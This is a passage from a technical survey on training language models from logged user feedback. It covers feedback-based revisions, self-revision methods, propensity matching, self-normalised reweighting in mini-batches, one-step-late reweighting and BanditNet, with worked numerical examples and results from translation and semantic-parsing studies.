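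The reviser's instructions need careful wording. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) tells the reviser not to make the answer much longer unless the user asked for that, to follow safety guidelines even if the user objects, and not to mention the feedback. Without the last rule, a model trained on the revisions might learn to apologise for mistakes it hasn't made.

Revisions partly overcome the log's main limit, since a reviser can write an answer that the old model would never have given. But no user has rated the revision, so the evidence that it is better consists of one person's complaint about the original and the reviser's idea of how to fix it. If the reviser is a stronger model than the one being trained, its answers may help simply because a stronger model wrote them.

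### Controlling for a stronger reviser

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to 148,715 conversations between users and ChatGPT. GPT-4 found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in about 13% of them and summarised what each user seemed to prefer. It then wrote new answers that followed the summaries, and these were paired with the original answers, which were treated as rejected, to make 20,281 pairs. In a second version, the model in training wrote the preferred answer with the summary and the rejected answer without it. The researchers dropped pairs if GPT-4 judged that the preferred answer didn't fit the user's wishes.

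They trained three small models, first on the preferred answers and then with DPO on the pairs. For comparison, they used prompts from UltraFeedback, which contains no user feedback. For these prompts too, either GPT-4 or the model in training wrote the answers, and GPT-4 picked the better one. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness.

| Model | Before training | Own answers, no user feedback | Own answers, user feedback | GPT-4 answers, no user feedback | GPT-4 answers, user feedback |
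|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3% | 27.2% | 29.0% | 32.5% | 34.9% |
| LLaMA 3 | 22.9% | 28.8% | 30.1% | 32.2% | 34.2% |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7% | 38.3% | 42.6% | 40.6% | 39.4% |

Most of the improvement doesn't depend on user feedback. Phi 3 gained 10.6 points from GPT-4's feedback-based revisions and 8.2 points from GPT-4's answers to unrelated prompts. The revisions led by about 2 points for Phi 3 and LLaMA 3 but were slightly worse for Qwen 2. When the models wrote their own answers, training with user feedback scored 1.3 to 4.3 points higher, so there is some benefit even when GPT-4 doesn't write the answers, although it still summarised the complaints and checked the results. That benefit may not come from the complaints, because the two training sets also contain different prompts. Real conversations with several turns may be better training data than isolated instructions.

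Shi and colleagues also tested the models on 540 requests from users whose conversations they had kept out of training. With GPT-4 as the judge, LLaMA 3 trained on GPT-4's revisions beat LLaMA 3 trained on UltraFeedback by 45.5% to 38.8%. When the judge was given a checklist of what the user had wanted, the win rate rose to 50.8%. This test is closer to what an operator cares about, but its requests resemble the training data of the model trained on revisions and not that of the UltraFeedback model.

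A tighter control keeps the request and the reviser the same and removes only the complaint. Liu and colleagues did this with 1,000 criticised answers from LMSYS. A stronger model rewrote each answer using the complaint and also answered the request from scratch. A reward model that wasn't given the complaints scored the fresh answers above the originals 86% of the time, and the complaint-based rewrites above the originals only 61% of the time. Compared directly, the complaint-based rewrites beat the fresh answers 19% of the time, or 48% when the reward model was given the complaint. By this measure, the stronger model accounts for the whole improvement.

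The judges' blind spot that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found in 2026 explains part of this result. Their study used the same control and still found one gain, which was that revisions written with the user's complaint more often fixed the problem it described. That doesn't show that training a model on such revisions improves its first answers to other people.

### Letting the model revise itself

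Wang and colleagues designed their system, UNO, so that the model being trained revises its own answers, which means any improvement can't be attributed to a stronger model's writing. The base model first turns each complaint into short rules. For example, if a user complains that a news report about a scientific paper is too technical, the model might derive rules to use plain language and to stress the practical impact. It then revises its answer to follow the rules, which gives a preferred answer (the revision) and a rejected one (the original).

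Training directly on these revisions or pairs gave inconsistent results in tests with two models, four groups of tasks and simulated users. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the revisions raised its score on two groups and lowered it on the other two. On tasks with long inputs and short outputs, fine-tuning phi-4 on the revisions lowered its score from 46.5 to 39.0, and using DPO on the pairs instead lowered it to 32.6.

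UNO therefore decides separately for each cluster of similar requests and rules:

1. The base model guesses, without seeing the log, which rules a good answer should follow. A second model measures how far the guesses are from the rules that users' complaints produced.
2. If they are close, UNO trains a small add-on to the model, called an adapter, on the pairs. It keeps the adapter only if its answers beat the base model's often enough on held-out requests.
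3. If the guesses are far off, or the adapter fails its test, UNO trains a critic instead. The critic predicts what a user would complain about, and the base model revises its draft before replying.

The reason for the first step is that a large gap could mean either that users have information the model lacks or that the feedback is noise, and the model can't distinguish the two cases. With a critic, the operator can use such feedback without changing the model that writes the answers.

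The full system beat the base model in all eight comparisons, by 0.8 to 6.1 points on the benchmark's scale. The adapters alone changed scores by between −0.1 and 3.5 points, so a good part of the gain came from the critic. Using the critic made replies take 1.5 to 1.8 times as long on average. Some of its gain may come from writing a second draft at all, because the main comparison doesn't include a base model that criticises and revises its own work without any log. Simulated users may also complain more clearly than real ones. UNO also beat the alternatives on a set of real conversations, but other models had written the answers in that log.

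Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the rewriting altogether. Their method has the model score the logged answer twice, once as usual and once with the user's next message added to the prompt. For each token, the training signal is

A = log (probability with the user's message / probability without it).

Training makes tokens with a positive A more likely and tokens with a negative A less likely. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or no. The model says yes but adds a sentence, and the user objects. Suppose the first word of the added sentence had a probability of 0.6 before the objection and 0.03 after it. Its A is −3.0, so training makes that word less likely but hardly affects the "yes". A thumbs-down can't identify which tokens were at fault in this way. If the user's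 next message changes the subject instead, the two probabilities are nearly equal, and training on that row barely changes the model.

They trained four models on about 14,000 of the WildFeedback conversations. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and improved slightly on tests of instruction-following, mathematics and coding, creative writing and general knowledge. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding. Two versions of Olmo3-7B gained about a point each. When Qwen3-8B was trained on conversations drawn at random instead of chosen for their feedback, its gain on AlpacaEval 2 was 1.4 points instead of 2.6, and its mathematics and coding score fell by 0.6.

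A further run suggests that these gains did not come from imitating the logged answers, which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval 2 score from 37.9% to 18.9%, and only creative writing improved among the five tests. Imitating the log helped at eBay because the logged system was better at the task than the model being trained. Here, many of the answers came from an older, weaker model, and over half of the conversations contained complaints.

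Each model acts as its own teacher, so a stronger reviser cannot explain the gains. The gains are modest, and Kleine Buening and colleagues do not report a run with shuffled follow-ups. This test would be easy to run, since it only requires pairing each answer with a follow-up from another conversation and training as before. If the gains come from the content of users' messages, they should disappear.

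In their experiments with simulated users, the model adapted closely to the feedback. When one simulated user kept asking for short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in more than 95% of comparisons after 200 exchanges. When the user's preference reversed, the model's answers changed to match. The researchers warn that the method can't by itself distinguish helpful corrections from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

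## Learning when only the model's top answer was shown

An assistant that always shows its most probable answer logs one answer per request, each with a propensity of 1. Importance weighting can still turn this log into a training objective, and in 2017 Lawrence and colleagues used versions of that objective to improve translation systems that had never explored. However, a model can maximize the objective by copying the old model. Reweighting is the standard fix, but a model that maximizes the reweighted objective may stop producing most of the logged answers.

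### Propensity matching

When every propensity is 1, the division by the propensity drops out of the importance-weighted estimate and leaves

V̂(π) = (1/n) × the sum over all rows of r × π(y | x).

Lawrence and colleagues named this objective deterministic propensity matching, or *propensity matching* for short.

The propensity is 1 even if the old model gave its top answer a low probability. That probability may be only 0.2, with the other 0.8 spread over many less likely answers, and the model will still show the top answer every time. Training usually starts from a copy of the old model, so the new model can start out giving a logged answer a probability of 0.2 although the answer's propensity is 1.

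This formula does not correct for the old model's choices. In the earlier log of 1,000 requests, users approved 570 of 950 short answers and 40 of 50 long answers. If an operator had lost the propensities and entered 1 everywhere, the formula would score "always short" at 0.57 and "always long" at 0.04, whereas the correct propensities give 0.60 and 0.80. Even when the propensities really are 1, the formula gives unseen answers a score of 0.

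The objective can even favour answers that users disliked. Suppose a log has two rows, with rewards of 1 and 0.2, and the new model starts by giving each logged answer a probability of 0.2. The objective is (1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2) / 2 = 0.12. If training raises the poor answer's probability to 1 and leaves the good answer's unchanged, the objective rises to (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.20. This happens because the poor answer's reward of 0.2 is still higher than the 0 for answers outside the log.

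Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, proved that this is a general flaw. If all rewards are above 0, the objective is highest when every logged answer has a probability of 1. Each row contributes r × π(y | x) / n, which grows with the probability, and when the requests differ, raising one row's probability doesn't lower another's. The old system always gave the logged answers, so a training run that reached the maximum would reproduce it on those requests, including its worst answers.

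### Reweighting over the whole log

Reweighting divides by the sum of the probabilities instead of by the number of rows:

reweighted score = the sum of r × π(y | x) / the sum of π(y | x).

The score is now a weighted average of the logged rewards, so giving one row more weight reduces the share of the others. In the two-row example, the score starts at 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.60. Raising the poor answer's probability to 1 lowers the score to 0.40 / 1.20 = 0.33, so training no longer favours that change.

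The two objectives differ because they respond differently to a constant c added to every reward. The plain objective changes by c times the average probability the model gives to the logged answers, so a positive constant encourages the model to repeat those answers and a negative one encourages it to avoid them. Every model's reweighted score changes by exactly c, so the ranking of models stays the same. The table shows this for the two-row log when the operator subtracts 1.2 from both rewards.

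| Probability of good answer, poor answer | Plain | Plain, after subtracting 1.2 | Reweighted | Reweighted, after subtracting 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2 (start) | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 0.2, 1 | 0.20 | −0.52 | 0.33 | −0.87 |
| 1, 0.2 | 0.52 | −0.20 | 0.87 | −0.33 |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

With the original rewards, a model that always repeats both answers scores best on the plain objective. After the subtraction, a model that gives neither scores best, although the users' opinions haven't changed. In both cases, the model that raises the probability of only the good answer has the best reweighted score.

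Swaminathan and Joachims showed in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (2015) that this matters in practice. A model can improve its score by changing the total weight of the log instead of choosing better answers, a problem they call *propensity overfitting*. On one of their datasets, each item had 22 possible labels and the feedback was the number of labels the system got wrong. When they kept these penalties as positive numbers, the model trained without reweighting avoided almost all the logged answers and got an average of 17.3 labels wrong on new items, which is worse than random guessing. When they shifted the penalties to be negative, it got 2.2 wrong. The model trained with reweighting got 2.1 wrong on either scale.

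Those logs contained random variation, which justifies reweighting in a way that a deterministic log can't. If the old model had some chance of giving every answer, the weights average 1 in the long run, so dividing by their average removes noise and, with enough data, barely changes the estimate. In a deterministic log, the average weight is the share of the new model's probability that remains on logged answers. This follows from Sachdeva and colleagues' result that the average weight and the unsupported probability add up to 1. At the start of the two-row example that share is 0.2, so 80% of the new model's probability is on answers missing from the log.

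The two objectives fill this gap with different guesses:

plain: 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.12

reweighted: 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.60.

The plain objective treats unseen answers as having zero reward, while the reweighted one treats them as having the same average reward as the logged answers the new model still gives. The second assumption is often more plausible, but it is still a guess. For the support assistant that gave only short answers, a new model that gives long answers half the time, regardless of the request, scores 0.60 under reweighting whether users like or dislike long answers.

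Subtracting a baseline also means guessing the reward for unseen answers. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, proved that for large logs, reweighting is equivalent to subtracting the new model's own value from every reward, weighting the results, and adding that value back. They also proved that the baseline with the least noise is at least as accurate as reweighting. Their proof assumes that the weights average 1. When the weights average 0.2, a baseline b gives an estimate of 0.12 + 0.8 × b, so b is the reward that the operator assumes for unseen answers. The log can't show which b is right, and low noise is no reason to think that a particular b is.

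### How reweighting fails

A reweighted average can't exceed the highest reward in the log. It reaches that maximum whenever the model gives some probability, however small, to top-rated rows and none to the other rows in the log. In the two-row example, a model that gives the good answer with a probability of 0.001 and never gives the poor one gets the same perfect score of 1 as a model that always gives the good answer.

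Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler proved this in general. The reweighted objective reaches its maximum when at least one top-rated row keeps some probability and every row with a lower reward has none. The model can therefore reach the maximum by dropping answers that users rated just below the top, and even most of the top-rated ones.

A single training step shows how this comes about. It pushes each logged answer's probability up or down according to

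π(y | x) × (r − current reweighted score).

Suppose a log has three answers with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.2, each with a probability of 0.2. The reweighted score is 0.67, so training encourages the first two and discourages the third. Once the third answer's probability has fallen to zero, the score is 0.9 if the other two are still equally likely. The answer with a reward of 0.8 is now below average, so training starts to discourage it too. The score keeps rising as the model improves, until training discourages all but the top-rated answers.

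With thumbs instead of graded ratings, every liked answer has the top rating, so this rising standard doesn't penalize good answers. The remaining problem is what the model gives in place of the disliked answers. If the support assistant's log has 6,000 liked and 4,000 disliked short answers, a model can get a perfect score by keeping the liked answers and never giving the disliked ones. Its score would be the same whether it answered the other 4,000 requests with helpful long answers or with an invented refund policy.

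In the paper with the proofs, Lawrence and colleagues warn that nothing controls where this freed probability goes, and that the new system could end up worse than the old one. They note that stopping training when results on a separate validation set stop improving can keep the model away from the extreme. But this requires a way to score the new model's answers. Translation researchers have reference translations, whereas a chat operator usually has only ratings of the old answers. Lawrence and colleagues prefer to add a reward model that scores answers outside the log, so that the freed probability goes to answers with high predicted rewards.

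### The 2017 translation study

In their earlier study, Lawrence and colleagues tried to adapt translation systems built for one kind of text to another. They trained a German-to-English system on parliamentary debates, web pages and news commentary, then had it translate 122,000 sentences from TED talks. They also trained a French-to-English system on parliamentary debates and had it translate 30,000 sentences of news commentary. They logged only the top translation of each sentence, and simulated a user's rating with a single-sentence version of BLEU, which measures how closely a translation overlaps with a human one.

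They then trained the systems on these logs using the reweighted objective, with and without a reward model. A "tuned" version multiplied the reward model's predictions by a factor chosen to reduce noise. For comparison, they made a second set of logs by sampling translations at random from the same systems, and trained on those with proper importance weights. The table shows the gains in BLEU on test sentences.

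| Training method | TED, top answer only | TED, randomised log | News, top answer only | News, randomised log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Reweighting and reward model | 1.41 | 2.04 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| Reweighting and tuned reward model | 2.02 | 2.09 | 1.13 | 0.95 |

Tuning the same systems directly on human translations gained 2.82 points on TED talks and 2.81 on news. Reweighting alone achieved about a quarter of that gain on TED talks and a third on news. The tuned reward model raised the share to 72% on TED talks and 40% on news. Lawrence and colleagues did not report a run with plain propensity matching, so the results don't show how much reweighting itself contributed.

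All six gains from the top-answer logs were statistically significant, so learning without exploration worked in this setting. The two kinds of log differed significantly in only one of the six pairs, the TED result with the untuned reward model, where the randomised log did better by 0.63 points. From this, Lawrence and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that it is acceptable to log only the top translation. They went further on their conference poster: "deterministic logging as good as stochastic".

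The lack of a significant difference between the logs doesn't show that they work equally well, because the test sets may have been too small to detect one. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimated that a typical translation test set of 2,000 sentences has about a 75% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 BLEU point. The news test set was that size, and the TED set had 3,000 sentences. The study's tests may have been more sensitive than this, because they detected differences of about 0.6 on TED talks. On news, however, the gain of 0.81 from the randomised log fell short of the significance level that all the other gains reached. The tests could easily have missed a real difference of a few tenths of a point between the logs.

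To support a claim of equality, the researchers would have needed to decide in advance how large a difference matters, then show that the plausible range for the true difference lies within that limit. The differences in the other five pairs are small, between 0.07 and 0.18 points, with the top-answer log ahead in three and the randomised log in two. That is good reason to suspect that randomisation added little here. But the significance tests compared translations of a fixed set of sentences, so they don't measure how much the results would change with another random draw of the log. The results could also be similar because importance weighting made poor use of the extra variety in the randomised log.

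The setting was also favourable because the simulated ratings were detailed, honest and available for every sentence, and they measured nearly the same thing as the final test. The researchers also used validation sentences with human translations to choose the learning rate, the batch size and when to stop training, which guards against the failures described above. In the eBay experiment, which used real star ratings, a mini-batch version of the same objective brought no gain.

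### Why the study doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem

Langford and colleagues proved that a log can leave a new model's value completely undetermined if the old model chose its answers according to the request. The translation systems chose their answers this way, yet their logs were useful. The two results are compatible because the theorem covers any combination of requests, answers and rewards, including cases where feedback on one request reveals nothing about another. The translation systems, however, applied the same 12 or 14 weights to every sentence. For instance, one weight might determine how much a system favours fluent English over a literal translation. If literal translations earn poor ratings in thousands of sentences, training lowers their score in all other sentences too.

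In both worlds from the earlier discussion of the theorem, the logged short answers to simple questions earn 0 and the logged long answers to troubleshooting requests earn 1. A model that shares one value for each style across both kinds of request would rate long answers higher and use them everywhere. This raises the average reward from 0.5 to 1 in world B but gains nothing in world A, where long answers to simple questions also earn 0. If the short answers had earned 0.5 and the unseen long ones 0, the same change would have made the assistant worse.

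Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, showed when natural variety in the requests can replace deliberate exploration. They assume that each option's reward is a weighted sum of the request's features, with unknown weights for each option. Their learner always picks the option with the highest estimated reward and updates its estimates after each user. They proved that with two options, this learner needs no deliberate exploration if the requests satisfy *covariate diversity*, which roughly means that whatever the current estimates, each option looks best for a sufficiently varied set of requests. Without this condition, or with more than two options, the learner succeeds only with some probability and can get stuck on a poor option.

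The theorem assumes a learner that keeps changing its choices as it learns, so it doesn't cover a fixed log, but part of its reasoning still applies. If short and long answers each appear across varied requests, and the assumption about weighted sums is correct, an analyst can estimate how the value of each style changes with the request and fill in the missing combinations. This is impossible in the two worlds, because each style appears with only one kind of request. Bastani and colleagues also propose a test that detects when an option hasn't received varied enough requests, at which point their algorithm starts to explore. An operator who has ruled out exploration could run a similar check, but would have to treat a failure as a reason not to trust the log on that option.

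A language model also shares its parameters across requests, so feedback on one answer affects others. But its billions of parameters make both failures easier to produce, because it can come much closer to memorising which answers to repeat and which to avoid. The translation system in the 2017 study had only 14 weights, which helped spread the feedback across sentences. The small number of weights also limited both failures. The system couldn't set the probabilities of 122,000 translations one by one, so it could hardly repeat every logged answer or drop all but the top-rated ones.

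The probabilities are also harder to use with a chat model. Lawrence and colleagues computed each translation's probability relative to a list of the system's 1,000 best candidates, then sharpened the distribution so that the top candidate got most of the probability. With their setting, two candidates at 0.6 and 0.4 would move to about 0.88 and 0.12. For a chat model, the probability of an exact text shrinks with every token. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a 20-token answer is more than 10¹⁷ times as probable as a 200-token answer. Both objectives weight each row by that probability, so a model trained on a log of mixed lengths would in effect learn only from the shortest answers.

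Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026) show in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* that standard importance weighting is badly biased when a shop or video site always shows the same ranking for the same request. Their alternative relies on the unpredictability of users' clicks. In one of their examples, the old system always puts a certain product third, where 20% of users click on it. A new ranking system would raise this to 48%, so the method gives each logged purchase that followed a click on the product a weight of 0.48 / 0.20 = 2.4. The method assumes that whether a user buys a product after clicking on it doesn't depend on the other products in the list. It also needs good estimates of the click rates, and the old system must have shown every product that the new one might show. An assistant that displays a single answer doesn't meet that last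 condition, because users can't click on an answer they never saw.

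## Whether reweighting works in mini-batches

Reweighting compares each logged answer with an average over the whole log, but a large network learns from a few answers at a time. Researchers have tried enlarging the batches, dividing within each mini-batch, dividing by an out-of-date average of the log, and replacing the division with a baseline. These methods have different gradients, even though they look like versions of one calculation. The version designed for deterministic logs leaves out the term that discourages poor answers.

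### Why a training step can't use the whole log

Under whole-log reweighting, the update from each logged answer depends on the log's current reweighted score, which depends on the model's probability for every logged answer. Each training step changes those probabilities. Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, trained on a log of 22,765 answers in mini-batches of 80, or about 285 steps per pass through the log. Recalculating every probability after each step would require about 6.5 million calculations per pass. Lawrence and Riezler put the extra time at 5.5 hours per pass and ruled this out, even though their network was tiny by current standards.

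Estimating the gradient from a random sample of rows works for most objectives but not for this one, because whether training should encourage an answer depends on the score of the whole log as well as on that answer's row. *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke, 2018) proves that no calculation on a sample of rows gives the right gradient on average. If one did, swapping one row of the log for another would change the total by an amount that depended only on those two rows. Because the objective is a ratio, the change also depends on all the other rows.

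### Dividing within the mini-batch

The obvious shortcut is to treat each mini-batch as a small log. Each answer gets a weight w, which is its probability divided by the sum of the probabilities in the batch, and the batch's score S is the sum of w × r. The resulting push on each answer is

w × (r − S).

This keeps the main benefit of reweighting. Adding a constant to every reward raises S by the same constant and leaves the pushes unchanged, so the choice of reward scale no longer determines whether the model copies the log or avoids it.

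However, training now compares an answer only with the others in its batch. If the batch has one answer, w is 1 and S equals r, so the push is zero whatever the reward. The push is also zero if every answer in the batch has the same reward. When 95% of ratings are positive, a batch of eight has only positive ratings 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and the model learns nothing from those batches. The share falls to 21% for batches of 30 and 1.7% for batches of 80.

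If all the answers have similar probabilities, the other batches make up for most of the push lost in these empty ones. Whole-log reweighting pushes a liked answer up in proportion to 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, while a batch of seven likes and one dislike pushes it up in proportion to 1 − 0.875 = 0.125. Song and colleagues derived the exact factor for a baseline computed from a group of N answers. By the same algebra, the batches here deliver on average 1 − 1/N of the full gradient, or seven-eighths for batches of eight. The operator loses computing time, but training still moves in the right direction.

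An operator can avoid the waste by filling each batch with equal numbers of liked and disliked answers. If the probabilities are similar, this makes the average training update about six times as large without changing its direction. But the model trains on the few disliked answers many times and may memorise them.

Unequal probabilities cause a more serious distortion, because the average batch score then differs from the score of the whole log. Suppose a log has two liked answers with a probability of 0.2 each and two disliked answers with a probability of 0.6 each. Its reweighted score is 0.4 / 1.6 = 0.25. A random batch of two scores 1 if both answers are liked, 0 if both are disliked and 0.25 if it has one of each. The average over the six possible pairs is 0.33. If the two liked answers always shared a batch, the average would stay at 0.5 regardless of the model's probabilities.

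Combining the batches correctly means weighting each one by its total probability. *Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* (2025) does something similar when it reuses old samples, multiplying each sample's weight within its batch by a weight for the whole batch. In the example, batches with totals of 0.4 and 1.2 give (0.4 × 1 + 1.2 × 0) / 1.6 = 0.25, the right score. But 1.6 is the sum over the whole log, which the shortcut was meant to avoid computing.

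### Why long answers need length normalisation

The distortion becomes extreme when the answers are long. If the log-probabilities of two answers differ by 10, their weights in a batch of two are 0.99995 and 0.00005. A difference that large is ordinary, since two 200-token answers reach it if one's tokens are about 5% more probable than the other's.

In a batch of two, the push on each answer is the difference in rewards multiplied by both weights. Equal weights multiply to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Weights of 0.99995 and 0.00005 multiply to about 0.00005, which makes the push more than 5,000 times weaker. A larger batch doesn't help much if one answer is far more probable than the rest, because that answer's reward almost entirely determines the batch's score.

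Kreutzer and colleagues dealt with this in their eBay experiments by replacing the probability of the whole translation with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If two 100-token answers have log-probabilities of −50 and −60, dividing by the length gives −0.5 and −0.6, and the weights become 0.52 and 0.48.

Length normalisation restores the comparison but changes the objective. The weights are now nearly equal whatever the model does, so the push on each answer is close to its reward minus the batch's average reward. This makes the method fine-tuning with a baseline, and its score no longer estimates how well the new model would do. Dividing by length also gives each token of a long answer a weaker push than each token of a short one.

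### Very large batches

In their 2017 translation study, Lawrence and colleagues tried batches of 10,000 and 30,000 sentences and chose between them using validation sentences. The larger batch covered the entire news log, so it involved no approximation. They warned that small batches might make the sums unreliable.

Such batches were practical because the systems had few parameters. Lawrence and colleagues described normalising over the log as a memory bottleneck for neural networks, but a program can limit memory use by going through a large batch twice before it updates the model. On the first pass, it computes only the probabilities, which it uses to calculate each answer's weight and the batch's score. On the second, it computes the gradients a few answers at a time and adds them up. This takes about a third more computation than ordinary training and hardly any more memory.

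The main drawback of large batches is that they allow fewer updates. With batches of 10,000, a pass through Lawrence and Riezler's log would allow two updates instead of 285. A log of a million rated answers would allow 100 per pass, which may be enough for an operator who wants to change an existing model only slightly. Large batches also don't correct for unequal probabilities, so long answers would still need length normalisation.

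### One-step-late reweighting

Lawrence and Riezler proposed a cheaper method for deterministic logs. Every so often, the program computes the average probability of all the logged answers using the current copy of the model, and stores it. Until the next refresh, each training step uses

(the average of r × π(y | x) over the mini-batch) / (the stored average).

They call this *one-step-late reweighting*, after an older statistical technique that also evaluates part of a formula with earlier values. They say it "retains all desired properties of the reweighting", but concede that it loses the usual formal justification.

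The paper's own gradients don't support the first claim. The stored average comes from an earlier copy of the model, so it is a constant in the current training step. Dividing by a constant changes the gradient's length but not its direction. The gradient for whole-log reweighting has a second term, which subtracts the average direction of all the logged answers and so pushes down answers with below-average rewards. The one-step-late gradient lacks this term.

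The two-row log from the earlier discussion of reweighting shows the difference. Its answers have rewards of 1 and 0.2, and the model gives each answer a probability of 0.2.

| Objective | Push on the good answer | Push on the poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity matching | +0.20 | +0.04 |
| One-step-late reweighting | +1.00 | +0.20 |
| Whole-log reweighting | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| One-step-late, with the stored score subtracted | +0.40 | −0.40 |

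One-step-late reweighting makes the poor answer more likely, as the plain objective does, but with a push five times as strong. Adding a constant to every reward can still change what the model learns. In a later overview, Kreutzer and colleagues give the one-step-late formula and say that self-normalisation discourages raising the probability of low-reward answers. That is true of whole-log reweighting but not of the one-step-late formula.

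The last row of the table shows a simple fix. At each refresh, the program stores both the log's average probability and its reweighted score, and subtracts that score from every reward until the next refresh. The mini-batch gradient is then, on average, close to the true one as long as the stored values are recent. Lawrence and Riezler didn't test this version, and it would still have the weaknesses of exact reweighting, such as the tendency to drop all but the top-rated answers.

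The same fault can arise in batch reweighting if the program treats the batch's sum as a constant. An operator can check for this by giving the program a batch in which every answer has the same reward. The gradient should be zero. If it isn't, the program is only rescaling its steps.

### The semantic-parsing study

Lawrence and Riezler tested their method on a *semantic parser*, a model that turns a question such as "How many hotels are there in Paris?" into a database query. They used OpenStreetMap, a public map, as the database. They trained a starting parser on 2,000 questions paired with correct queries, then logged its most probable query for other questions.

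Most people can't read database queries, so the researchers converted each query into a short form that listed statements about it, such as the name of the town and the type of place. Nine recruited people marked each statement right or wrong, averaging about 16 seconds per query. They gave feedback on 995 queries, of which 531 were entirely right. For a larger test, the researchers simulated feedback on all 22,765 queries by comparing them with the correct ones, and 46% were entirely right.

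The table gives F1 scores on 2,000 test questions, averaged over three training runs. F1 combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of non-empty answers that were correct.

| Training | Human feedback | Simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting parser) | 57.45 | 57.45 |
| Fine-tuning on entirely correct queries | 57.79 | 63.22 |
| Propensity matching | 58.04 | 61.80 |
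| Propensity matching, one-step-late | 58.01 | 62.91 |
| Token-level rewards | 58.11 | 63.85 |
| Token-level rewards, one-step-late | 58.44 | 64.41 |

With human feedback, adding one-step-late reweighting to propensity matching made no difference. With simulated feedback, it added 1.11 points, a statistically significant gain, but the result was still slightly below plain fine-tuning on the correct queries. The method only rescales the gradient, so the gain must come from the size of the training steps, and better tuning of the learning rate might have achieved the same.

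Token-level rewards helped more. To assign them, Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Counterfactual Learning from Human Proofreading Feedback for Semantic Parsing*, mapped each statement back to the words of the query it described. This required switching to log-probabilities, which let them add up the tokens of a query separately. Training raises the probability of the tokens that people marked right and ignores the rest.

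The switch also removes the factor π(y | x) from the gradient, so queries to which the model assigns low probability no longer count for less. The resulting method is close to ordinary fine-tuning on the correct parts of each query. Its main advantage is that it can use the 464 queries that were only partly right. With human feedback, the combination of token-level rewards and one-step-late reweighting was the only method that significantly beat fine-tuning on the correct queries, but it wasn't significantly better than token-level rewards alone in either test.

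The researchers also varied how often they refreshed the stored average, using token-level rewards and simulated feedback.

| Refresh | F1 |
|---|---|
| No division | 63.85 |
| Once, at the start | 63.82 |
| Every pass through the log | 64.26 |
| Four times per pass | 64.41 |

Dividing by one fixed number throughout had no effect, as expected from the gradients. The study used Adadelta, an optimiser that largely cancels a constant factor because it sets its steps according to the size of recent gradients. Refreshing the stored average more often helped a little, perhaps because the average grows as the logged queries become more probable, which makes later steps smaller. The gain of 0.56 over no division wasn't statistically significant, but refreshing four times per pass was significantly better than computing the average once.

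The study couldn't show whether the missing term matters, because a query or token marked wrong had a reward of 0, and neither version of propensity matching directly raises the probability of an answer with a reward of 0. If star ratings were converted to a scale from 0 to 1, a two-star answer would have a reward of 0.25, and one-step-late reweighting would make it more likely.

The parser learned something useful from a deterministic log. When asked for the closest florist to Manchester, the starting parser searched for places tagged as retail land, whereas the best trained parser used the correct tag for a florist's shop. Nearly all the corrections were of this kind. These gains plausibly came from shared words, since the log can contain the right tag in the answer to another question.

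### BanditNet

Joachims and colleagues replaced the division with a baseline, in a method they call BanditNet. The model with the best reweighted score has some average weight, say 1. Among all models with an average weight of 1, the one with the best ratio is also the one with the best numerator. So instead of maximising a ratio, training can maximise the plain importance-weighted estimate while holding the average weight fixed. A standard technique, the Lagrange multiplier, turns that restriction into a constant b subtracted from every reward:

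the average of (r − b) × π(y | x) / p.

This is an ordinary average over rows, so mini-batches of any size give the right gradient. The right value of b is unknown, and BanditNet finds it by trial:

1. Choose several values of b and train a separate model with each.
2. After training, compute each model's average weight and reweighted score over the whole log.
3. Discard models whose average weight is far from 1, and keep the one with the best score.

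The search is manageable because it involves a single number, and raising b never increases the average weight of the resulting model.

Joachims and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. A deliberately mediocre policy guessed a category for each photograph and was wrong 49% of the time. The log recorded only the guess, its propensity and whether it was right. A network trained on this log misclassified 8.2% to 13% of new photographs, depending on the amount of data. With enough data, it matched a network trained on the correct categories.

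When a right guess earned a reward of 1 and a wrong guess 0, baselines between about 0 and 0.2 gave the best results. With a baseline of 1, which turned these rewards into 0 and −1, the trained network did worse than the policy that had produced the log. A baseline of 0 is plain importance weighting, so the plain objective was already within the good range on this reward scale. Searching for a baseline therefore mainly protects against a badly chosen scale.

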